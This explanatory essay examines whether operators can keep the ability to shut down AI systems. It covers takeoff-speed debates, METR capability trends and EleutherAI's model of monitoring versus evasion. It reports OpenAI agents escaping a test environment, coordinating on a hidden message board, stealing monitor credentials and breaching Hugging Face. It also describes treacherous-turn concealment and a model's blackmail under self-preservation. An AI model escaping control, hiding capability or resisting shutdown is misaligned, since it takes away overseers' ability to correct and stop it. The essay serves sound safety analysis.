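# Keeping the ability to shut down AI as its capabilities grow gradually

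## What a shutdown option consists of, and what gradual progress means

The shutdown option is the practical ability to stop an AI system when one decides to, with consequences one is willing to accept. Doubts about whether operators will have this option became a practical matter in July 2026, when a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped the controls that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had set around them and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Before then, the doubts came mainly from theorists. Most people assume that an operator will switch off an AI system if it turns dangerous, and that if AI improves gradually, operators will have time to make sure the switch works.

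Anybody can shut down a single computer by pulling the plug, but the most capable models run across many machines at once. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* remarks, "There's no single plug to pull." The Indian Express (2026) adds that the data centres are scattered across the globe and contain backup systems that save workloads in an outage. Engineers have put a lot of work into these protections for good commercial reasons, but the same protections make cutting the power an ineffective way to shut down a model.

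The wiring is the lesser part of the trouble, though. Somebody has to be standing near the plug, know that the time has come, and have permission to pull it. A shutdown needs five things:

1. Someone notices the danger in time.
2. Someone with the authority to stop the system decides to do so.
3. The system does not resist.
4. The switch reaches every running copy.
5. Those who pay for the stop can bear the cost.

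A shutdown requires all five conditions, so the option is lost if any one of them fails. As an invented example, suppose that each condition holds 90% of the time, given that the ones above it hold. The shutdown then succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Making only the switch flawless, which is the part that public discussion of "kill switches" is mostly about, would raise the probability to about 66%.

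Operators can't use a shutdown option against misbehaviour they don't notice, and noticing is already unreliable. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses AI to monitor AI and has tested whether the monitors catch sabotage. Axios reports that, of 40 simulated attacks, the monitors missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Attacks designed for a test are presumably harder to spot than everyday misbehaviour, so these results don't show how much the monitors miss in normal use.

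Someone also has to decide when to use a shutdown option. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed the default for its responders: they must pause the suspicious activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule binds only OpenAI's staff, and The Indian Express lists who should control a kill switch and when they may use it among the open questions. The same article cites Anthropic's 2025 finding that its best model at the time would resort to blackmail and deception when its "self-preservation" was threatened, a difficulty that factory machines with emergency stops don't present.

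Open-weight models are the clearest failure of reach, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, report that one such model, GLM 5.3, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test for about $1,000 each. Its developer cannot recall the copies that other people hold.

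Even with everything else in place, an operator may decide against a shutdown because losing the AI would disrupt its work too much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a hint of how large that disruption could be at one company. OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

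### Four scales of stopping

"Switching off the AI" can mean at least four acts. The smallest is ending one agent session, which is a single run of an agent on a task. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt one request, session or agent and block the credentials the agent needs to continue.

Stopping one model means stopping every copy of it. Anthropic's staff, for instance, do research with several unreleased models. If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in one of these, it would have to end every session of that model, but it could move the work to an older model. It could not do that if it had to stop its whole fleet, meaning all the models it runs, including those in training. A developer might have to do this if it suspected that its agents had tampered with the monitoring system that all its models share. The largest shutdown would be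 a worldwide halt across companies. The slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 would be a milder form of this.

The five conditions matter to different degrees at each scale. One engineer can end a session and may lose only an afternoon's work. Only a company's leadership can stop its fleet, and the company loses its revenue while the stop lasts. Nobody has the authority to order a worldwide halt. An operator may therefore have the shutdown option at one scale but not at the next, and a demonstration that an agent stops on command is not evidence that its developer could stop the fleet.

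### Why gradual progress can still be fast

The hope that gradual progress will leave time goes back to a debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the debate to 2008, when Robin Hanson expected takeoff to happen gradually through many inventions over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. The researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradualist side and gave it a testable definition.

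*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. Christiano argues that takeoff will be slow. He reasons that whoever can build a remarkable thing could have built a slightly worse version earlier, and that this version would already have changed a great deal.

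Yudkowsky answers that some inventions, such as the nuclear bomb, have no slightly worse version. The ratio of neurons between humans and chimpanzees is about the same as between chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys, yet only humans developed mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was never selecting for science or technology, so large gains went unused until evolution found them by chance, whereas AI companies aim directly at usefulness and will take any easy gain as soon as they see it. The two disagree about whether developers can improve general intelligence gradually by aiming at usefulness. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

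If he is right, weaker systems will come before stronger ones, and operators can practise on them. But the word "slow" is misleading about how long they will have to practise. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with the older usage of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff can therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and only moderate by Bostrom's. Continuous progress, which means growth in capability without large jumps between one generation of systems and the next, doesn't imply any particular length. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. It discusses Tom Davidson's forecast, in which AI goes from 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and to significantly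 superhuman systems within another year.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model to show how this can happen. In the model, AI substitutes perfectly for human work, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows the results with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
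| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output nearly doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The first one-year doubling comes only afterwards, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, and the curve has no jumps. Yet AI adds about 2% to world output in year 1, which is easy to overlook, and four years later it produces three quarters of the total.

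How fast progress appears also depends on what people measure. One illustration from Yudkowsky's side of the argument is an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same throughout, but an operator who used the earlier years to predict how much would change in the next twelve months would underestimate it.

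### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human needs to complete the software tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023 on its newer set of tasks, and every 165 days on the older set. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on that index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They also found that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months.

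The pace of progress appears to have risen. Researchers from METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated, in a report of 5 November 2026, that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR thinks that AI caused most of the acceleration and that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

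To see what such rates mean for an operator, take a doubling time of four months, slightly shorter than METR's 131 days, and a model that can handle an eight-hour task. Two years contain six doublings, and

8 hours × 2⁶ = 512 hours,

which is about 13 working weeks of 40 hours. Today's operator can look over a day's work in the evening. In two years the same operator, still checking only finished tasks, would be letting a quarter of a year's work go by between checks. These are hours of human work, moreover, and the AI may need far fewer, so the time in which anyone could step in need not grow along with the task. Half of the gain, 256 hours, arrives in the last four months.

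The result depends heavily on the doubling time. After two years, the model's time horizon is about 380 hours if the doubling time is 131 days, and about 170 hours if it is 165 days. An error in the starting level matters less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a doubling time of four months, a shift of that size means the model reaches any given level about five months earlier or later.

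A harder objection is that equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that at an 80% success rate, the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. OpenAI's own figures partly support both views. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast growth, but the agents still failed at more than half of the shorter tasks.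 The eight-hour starting point in the example is therefore generous for real research. If the true figure were two hours, the 512-hour mark would come eight months later, assuming the same doubling time.

Progress may not stay gradual. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. An operator planning for shutdown cannot wait to find out which, because measurements of a new model may come some time after its release, or never, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns about its own figures.

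### The point of no return

*Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of forecasts from November 2026, defines the point of no return as the time after which human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome. It distinguishes this from visible takeover, when AIs are clearly in charge, and predicts that the ability to change course will decline gradually, with no single moment when it is lost.

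The point of no return can come before any visible loss of control, because people discover that they can no longer shut an AI down only when they try. Until then, everything looks much as it would if a shutdown were still possible. A copy of a model on a server that its developer does not know about causes no outage, and a monitor that misses sabotage produces the same log as one with no sabotage to find.

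Losing the shutdown option once need not be permanent. An operator who finds the faulty monitor can repair it and regain the option. The loss becomes permanent when repair is no longer possible, perhaps because it would take longer than the time that remains, or because the people doing it would have to rely on the systems they want to stop.

An AI system might also have reason to hide the change. In an example from *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a hostile AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it estimates that it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon humans could not survive. Its best plan is to behave for a year and seem less able than it is, so observers would see a year of disappointing progress. The example makes large assumptions, above all that the AI already has hostile aims and can conceal them consistently, but it does not require any jump in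 capability.

Economic growth would give no better warning. In November 2026 Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said, speaking for himself, that there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Under his 2018 definition, the sign of a slow takeoff is a four-year interval in which world output doubles. No such interval has occurred yet, so the danger he has in mind could arrive first. Mother Jones calls the six-month fear an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

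Forecasters mean different things by losing control. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote after METR's report that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small delegations to AI. Another reader asked what would follow if humanity had already lost control three months earlier. Growth rates in model capabilities cannot settle that question because they do not show whether anyone could still stop the models.

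## Whether early failures give warning in time

Gradual progress helps operators keep the shutdown option only if something tells them, while they still have it, that they may soon need it. Many people expect the failures of weaker AI systems to do this. They call a visible failure that falls short of a catastrophe, and that could prompt people to act, a warning shot. The argument that warning shots will come in time has four premises:

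1. Systems too weak to cause a catastrophe will fail in the same ways as systems strong enough to cause one.
2. People will notice these failures and survive them.
3. People will change how they build and run AI because of them.
4. The changes will still work on the next, stronger generation of systems.

If all four conditions hold, operators will have practised on a harmless version of every dangerous failure before the dangerous one occurs. Gradual progress makes this more plausible because each generation differs only a little from the one before.

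OpenAI has built part of its strategy on this reasoning. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that many people at the company thought it safest for artificial general intelligence to arrive soon and for the takeoff that followed to be slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case without fully endorsing it. The argument is that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because safety researchers can then experiment on powerful systems, governments tend to regulate after seeing problems, and the public adapts to AI by using it. Each generation of models can also help researchers make the next one safe, provided the gap between them is small.

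The same post gives a reason to hurry now. If developers hold back while chip makers keep producing, unused computing power piles up, and whoever resumes development can make a large jump. By this argument, a halt today might make the following years more dangerous. One commenter objects that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly sets the speed. Another guesses that a six-month pause now would mean about three fewer months during takeoff. If so, the pause is worth it unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months today. A third commenter thinks it is worth ten months today for safety research, but neither estimate is based on data.

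Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are hopeful for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that however quickly the models improve, AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them from the shop, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and they think defenders have advantages in solving it, such as access to the system's internals. However, this safeguard depends on cautious customers, and a developer runs a new model before any customer does, as the developer of the agents in the Hugging Face incident was doing.

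### A system that waits

The best-known objection is that a capable system might not fail early at all. It might cooperate while it is weak and pursue its own values once nobody can stop it, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn* explains that looking friendly in the meantime gives programmers less reason to shut the AI down or change its goals. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI would keep waiting even after it expected to win, as long as the improvement in its odds outweighed the downsides of delay.

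Smooth growth in capability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose an AI has a plan to escape human control, and a failed attempt would mean permanent shutdown. The plan's chance of failure is 64% today and halves every month. Each month the AI waits, there is a 1.5% chance that the operators replace it. After four months, the plan would succeed 96% of the time. Waiting another month would raise that to 98%, or about 96.5% after accounting for the risk of replacement, so the AI waits. After five months, waiting again would give it only a 97.5% chance after accounting for that risk, which is less than the 98% it already has, so it acts. The operators see five months of good behaviour, then an escape attempt with a 98% chance of success.

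Gradualists reply that less capable systems would try first and fail. Before any AI can hide its actions completely, there will be one that can hide only most of them, and it will leave traces. Yudkowsky accepts that such an AI will exist but doubts that it will do anything worth noticing. The incentive to act changes abruptly even though the ability to hide grows smoothly, because an AI that expects to conceal 95% of its actions has good reason to wait, while one that is sure of concealing everything has good reason to act.

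His answer depends on the AI being able to wait without much risk of being replaced. If the monthly chance of replacement in the example is 50% instead of 1.5%, the AI does best to act immediately. Its plan succeeds only 36% of the time, but waiting a month would give it half of 68%, which is 34%. Most such attempts would fail and serve as warning shots. This case is realistic because developers often replace their models, and Yudkowsky allows that a young AI might try to copy itself onto the internet because it expected its developers to erase it. He adds that it would probably keep quiet once it got there. The AI would also be in less of a hurry if it expected its successor to share its aims, because replacement would then do little to set those aims back.

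Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubts that a weak system could keep faking human values. He argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn them, since a web of lies soon becomes complicated. A post that Stuart Armstrong co-wrote generalizes this as the "sordid stumble", the claim that an AI without desirable values will give itself away before it becomes able to deceive people. *Treacherous Turn* says the dispute depends partly on how common deception is and on how complex and fragile human values are. Goertzel's argument is strongest if the AI has to deceive people who can check everything it does. It is weaker if operators check only a sample, because then the AI has to behave well only when it thinks someone is looking.

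### Whether people learn from what they see

In 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance at better than even that an AI would realize it could gain by taking over before it realized it should hide this. During that interval it would plot openly, which would give its operators a visible warning. When the plotting stopped, he expects the operators would conclude that their latest round of safety training had worked. A careful operator would consider that the AI might have learned to hide its plotting. His pessimism therefore rests largely on how people will respond to the warning. The interval may also be short for models that learn from human writing, because that writing is full of people guessing what others think of them.

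Developers learn from the failures they can measure. EleutherAI, an AI research group, examined five recent Anthropic model cards, the reports published with new models. Misbehaviour scores on the same audit halved about every four months from one model to the next. The deception rate measured by OpenAI's monitors fell from about 4.8% for o3 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

A falling misbehaviour score may mean that the developer removed the behaviour, or that the newer model became better at avoiding detection. Anthropic's model cards also give a reason to distrust the older audits. When Anthropic rescored an unchanged model with a newer version of the audit, the score tended to get worse, so either the earlier audit had missed some misbehaviour or the newer one tested the model in harder situations.

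Governments may learn less than developers do. Yudkowsky points to Covid-19, which had killed six hundred thousand Americans by the time he wrote but had changed the country's institutions very little. He expects existing agencies to treat an AI disaster as an opportunity to expand, and he doubts that their measures would address the cause. Christiano, the best-known defender of the view that takeoff will be gradual, disagrees with Yudkowsky about its speed but comes close to agreeing with him here. He isn't confident that people will use the time well. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) says that there may be no "fire alarm", and that even a consensus about the danger might lead to a totally unproductive response. He also expects no strong consensus until AI systems pose a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year.

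### Whether the lessons carry over

Even if people notice a failure and fix it, the fix still has to work on stronger systems. Yudkowsky expects developers to find a training method that removes visible plots in weak systems, confirm that it works in somewhat stronger ones, and then see it fail in the first system that can do serious damage. He argues that training against the plots people can detect leaves those they can't.

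He also uses a nuclear comparison to show why a small step can matter so much. In a nuclear pile, each neutron produces on average some number of new neutrons, and that number can change smoothly from 0.999 to 1.001. Starting from one neutron, after 10,000 generations the average is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005 neutrons in the one case, and

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000 in the other.

Someone who had worked only with the weaker pile would have seen every reaction die out. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree in part about whether AI has a threshold of this kind. Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it contributes about as much to progress as they do, and he sees no reason for its abilities to start doubling in seconds at that point.

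Even Christiano's picture leaves little time to apply the lessons, however. In the same discussion he suggested that once AI had made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals keep halving, they come to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months.

An operator who needs two months to investigate a failure and repair its cause would have time to do so during the first two doublings, but the third would end before the repair was ready.

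*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* argues that older models will do much of the safety work. On this view, people could rely on AI assistants and check the results, because judging safety research is much easier than doing it. A commenter replies that people will have no way to judge an AI's true abilities once it is smarter than they are. The assistants might also be unreliable, and their errors could pass from one generation of models to the next.

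### A model of the race between oversight and evasion

EleutherAI published a mathematical model of this problem in 2026. People rely on AI to find misbehaviour, and as AI improves, it gets better at both finding and hiding it. The model covers only the AI labour that goes into building more AI, and divides it into two pools. Uncooperative labour is work that a sufficiently good later audit would flag as misbehaviour, and that tends to make successor systems uncooperative too. Cooperative labour is work that would pass the audit and tends to make successors cooperative. The model counts labour by completed task, so the same system can contribute to both pools.

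Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, and h the amount of human labour for each unit of AI labour. EleutherAI starts with u = 5% and h = 5, because it estimates that AI currently speeds up human developers by about 20%. Uncooperative labour comes from two sources. Some leaks in by accident, when people or cooperative systems overlook a fault or when training has effects that nobody intended. The leakage rate k is 6.2% of their work, and nothing leaks back. The rest comes from uncooperative labour reproducing itself, at a rate r relative to cooperative labour. EleutherAI sets r at 1, so neither pool has an advantage. Together the sources produce

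G = k × (1 − u + h) + r × u.

Developers catch and fix a fraction f of this, which leaves U = (1 − f) × G. Some of the work they catch is lost, as when a filter blocks an answer, and the rest goes to cooperative use, as when they retrain the model. With 70% lost, total new production is

T = (1 − u) + h + r × u − 0.7 × f × G.

The uncooperative share moves towards its share of new production:

change in u = 1.75 × (U/T − u).

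This rate is measured per increase in AI labour by a factor of about 2.7, which takes roughly seven months on EleutherAI's central estimate. Because time is measured by this growth rather than by the calendar, the speed of takeoff does not appear in the equations. A slow takeoff follows the same path as a fast one but takes longer, and the extra time helps only if people use it to change something.

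Whether developers catch the misbehaviour depends on three stocks: problems they know about but have not fixed (b), problems they have fixed (s), and ways for misbehaviour to escape notice (e). These change as follows:

change in b = M/T − 1.27b − b

change in s = 1.27b − s

change in e = E/T − e

M is new monitoring, which people and cooperative AI produce. E is new evasion. Some of it comes from uncooperative AI, and EleutherAI assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour produces twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring. The rest is unintentional and arises because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch. Developers fix known problems at a rate of 1.27, and the last term in each line accounts for growth in AI, which dilutes the existing stock. Developers observe a fraction (b + s)/(b + s + e) of misbehaviour and have fixed a fraction f = s/(b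 + s + e). These fractions start at 50% and 28%.

As AI labour outgrows human labour, the uncooperative share rises even if nobody becomes more careless, because human labour no longer dilutes the work that reproduces itself. With 100 units of AI labour, 5 of them uncooperative, and 500 units of human labour, leakage produces about 36.9 units of uncooperative work and reproduction adds 5. Developers fix 28% of the total, which leaves 30.2 units out of 592, or about 5%, so the share stays where it is. Once AI labour has grown so much that human labour hardly matters, leakage produces 5.9 units out of every 100 and reproduction still adds 5. After fixing, 7.8 units remain out of 98, so the share rises from 5% to 8%.

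The uncooperative share stops rising if developers keep fixing enough of the uncooperative work. If they fix 28% of it, each unit leaves only 0.72 units behind, so the pool can't grow without leakage, and the share would settle at about 16%. But a larger uncooperative pool also produces more evasion, so the share instead settles at about 25%, where developers observe only about a third of misbehaviour instead of half. If uncooperative labour reproduced 1.4 times as well as cooperative labour, each unit would leave more than one unit behind even with 28% fixed, and the pool would grow by itself, like the stronger nuclear pile.

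### How soon the paths fail, and what they depend on

EleutherAI calls a path high-risk if the uncooperative share exceeds 10%, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. Its central estimate is 25%. To see how much the answer could vary, EleutherAI drew seven of the parameters at random from wide ranges. In 35% of the resulting scenarios, the share stayed below 10% in the long run.

The model measures time from parity, the point at which AI contributes as much labour as people do, which comes about a year after the model's starting point. Nothing special happens at parity, and no single handoff decides the outcome. Among the sampled paths that end above 20% uncooperative, the median crosses 20% about 1.4 years after parity. The fastest quarter cross within about five months of parity and the fastest tenth by around parity, while the slowest quarter take more than three years. The central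 path is slower than most of these. It passes 10% about 1.4 years after parity and takes more than five years to pass 20%.

The starting point may already be out of date. METR reported that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, which would put the company close to parity if score growth is a fair measure of labour. It may not be, but if the starting point is wrong in this way, every date would be too late by up to a year.

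The result is also sensitive to the other assumptions. The table shows what EleutherAI found when it changed one at a time.

| Change from the central estimate | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| AI leaks about half as much | Below 10% |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces less than 0.7 times as well as cooperative labour | Below 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Below 10% |
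| Known problems fixed six times as fast | Below 10%, but never below about 8% at any speed |
| Known problems fixed more slowly | Full takeover |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | About 1.5% |

The last row matters most. EleutherAI treats all the misbehaviour developers observe today as self-reproducing, although it concedes that most isn't. It expects this to change as AI improves, and describes its method of accounting for the change as crude. Anyone who thinks misbehaviour will rarely pass from one model to the next can accept all the equations and still expect a small uncooperative pool.

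Several other inputs are close to guesses. The starting share of 5% comes from dividing an observed rate of 2.5% by an assumed 50% chance that developers observe any given misbehaviour, and EleutherAI has no direct measurement of that chance. It also gives no strong reason for setting the advantage of evasion at 2 rather than 10. It holds the rates of leakage and reproduction constant, which is partly why the model's failures look smooth. When it let these rates fluctuate, the proportion of worlds that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size of the fluctuations. The proportion fell because a bad period can do permanent damage that the small lasting benefit of a good period doesn't offset.

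EleutherAI also assumes in its model that developers never move staff to safety work, slow down or stop, however much misbehaviour they observe. The 25% is therefore an estimate for the case where developers don't act on any warning.

### What an operator would see on the way

EleutherAI finds that sudden failures can be easier to see than gradual ones. It tested this on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one generation of AI abruptly turns against its developers. Newly uncooperative systems need time to learn how to hide, and until then even poor monitoring shows a rise in misbehaviour. If monitors catch only 10% of misbehaviour and the uncooperative share jumps from 5% to 50%, the observed rate goes from 0.5% to 5%. A gradual path to the same end showed no such rise, but EleutherAI had to assume unrealistically weak monitoring to construct it, so it illustrates a possibility and is not a forecast.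 The rise in the sudden case also depends on the systems not already knowing how to hide, and Yudkowsky thinks they may have learned this from human writing.

For less extreme paths, EleutherAI tried checking at parity whether observed misbehaviour was above today's level. Without the check, the chance that the uncooperative share stays below 10% is 35%. It rises to 60% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's and falls to 29% if it is higher. A low observed rate never proves that a path is good, because for every good path in the sample there is a bad one whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of it.

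These figures imply that an operator who stopped whenever the reading was above today's level would stop in nearly 90% of the bad worlds, but also in about two thirds of the good ones. The operator would be tempted to wait for a clearer reading because of so many false alarms. Once AI labour is five times human labour, about a year after parity, the same rule would produce false alarms in only about half of the good worlds. By then, between a quarter and a half of the paths that end above 20% have already crossed that level.

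## When OpenAI stopped its agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

From late May 2026, OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, with enough dates and times to show what its staff knew at each point and how they responded.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. In OpenAI's own attempts, 198 of the test's 898 tasks remain unsolved, and some are probably impossible. A persistent agent with an impossible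 task and a large budget had plenty of time to look for another way to pass.

### Warnings before the breach

The trouble began in training runs. On 8 May an agent received a task that required internet access, which was blocked. While trying to get around the block, it left a file on an internal service that agents used to download software. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the service came to be used as a message board. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet.

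Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw agents breaking the rules by accessing the internet. OpenAI's report mentions no decision to stop them.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders correctly traced the alarm to agents in the test, which were using the service as a message board and to move through the network, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. This was the clearest failure to decide in the incident, because the responders already knew what the agents were doing.

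The run went on for another week, until the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline that day, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the routes the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered, so they treated the episode as a security hole to repair. The tests resumed on 7 July.

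The repair held for a few hours of testing. At OpenAI's invitation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The earliest runs in the investigation's data start at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and a new message board followed that afternoon.

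OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the first board existed, so wiping the board didn't remove what they had learned from it. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. The rise was gradual enough to measure, but nobody was measuring it at the time. Yudkowsky worries that developers will fix the failure they can see and leave its cause in place, which is roughly what happened in the first week of July.

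OpenAI's agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. They ran their own commands on its servers that afternoon, and in under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected its own data. OpenAI didn't know for a week that its own agents were the attackers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

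### Ten days to a full stop

An alarm about a different attack led OpenAI to stop its agents. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual activity as agents were breaking into the company's own systems. OpenAI connected this activity with Hugging Face only the next day, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company.

| Date and time (UTC) | Time since the alarm | Event |
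|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | 0 | The monitoring tool raises an alarm |
| 19 July, 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 19 July, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | 1 day | OpenAI blocks the test from running at all |
| 23 July | 4 days | Staff report all work with the research model's family shut down |
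| 25 July | 6 days | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | 10 days | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

The summary of OpenAI's report dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its timeline shows responders stopping runs on the evening of the 19th. Even if the earlier date is right, the agents had more than five hours after the alarm before responders began stopping them. The secrets they read in that time included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, a detail highlighted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. If the agents had used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting them, it might not have raised the next alarm, but OpenAI doesn't report that they did.

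Ending the runs didn't undo what the agents had set up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, closed 311 places on the service where agents exchanged messages, and ended six programs that models had started. They also began rebuilding the compromised systems from scratch. Later agents can use what earlier ones leave behind. In one of the attacks on 19 July, a different internal model, related to OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, regained administrator access using material it found from earlier agents.

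Between 20 and 29 July, OpenAI went from stopping a test to stopping a model, which took much longer. OpenAI doesn't explain what was still running between the 23 July report that the model family was shut down and the 25 July order to stop all training and use. One version was still running when it turned up on 29 July, six days after the report. It had little traffic, which may be why staff had missed it.

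The delay probably did little harm, since OpenAI had cut the test environment's outside connections by then. But the agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems in 13 hours, and OpenAI took about 18 times as long to find and stop every version of the model family it was looking for.

### Which requirements of a shutdown failed

Of the five requirements of a shutdown, noticing and deciding failed outright. Individual employees noticed in May and again in June, but what they knew didn't reach the people who decided whether testing should continue. No one noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, although the agents wrote out their plans in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model produces before it acts. OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning, but it used them mainly on its staff's use of coding agents and not on research runs like these.

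The failure to decide is more worrying because stopping the run on 27 June would only have delayed some test results. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, it had no customers, and OpenAI never meant to release it. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the incident about whether OpenAI could bear the losses from stopping a model that its business depends on, but it does show that a company can fail to stop a system even when it would lose little by stopping.

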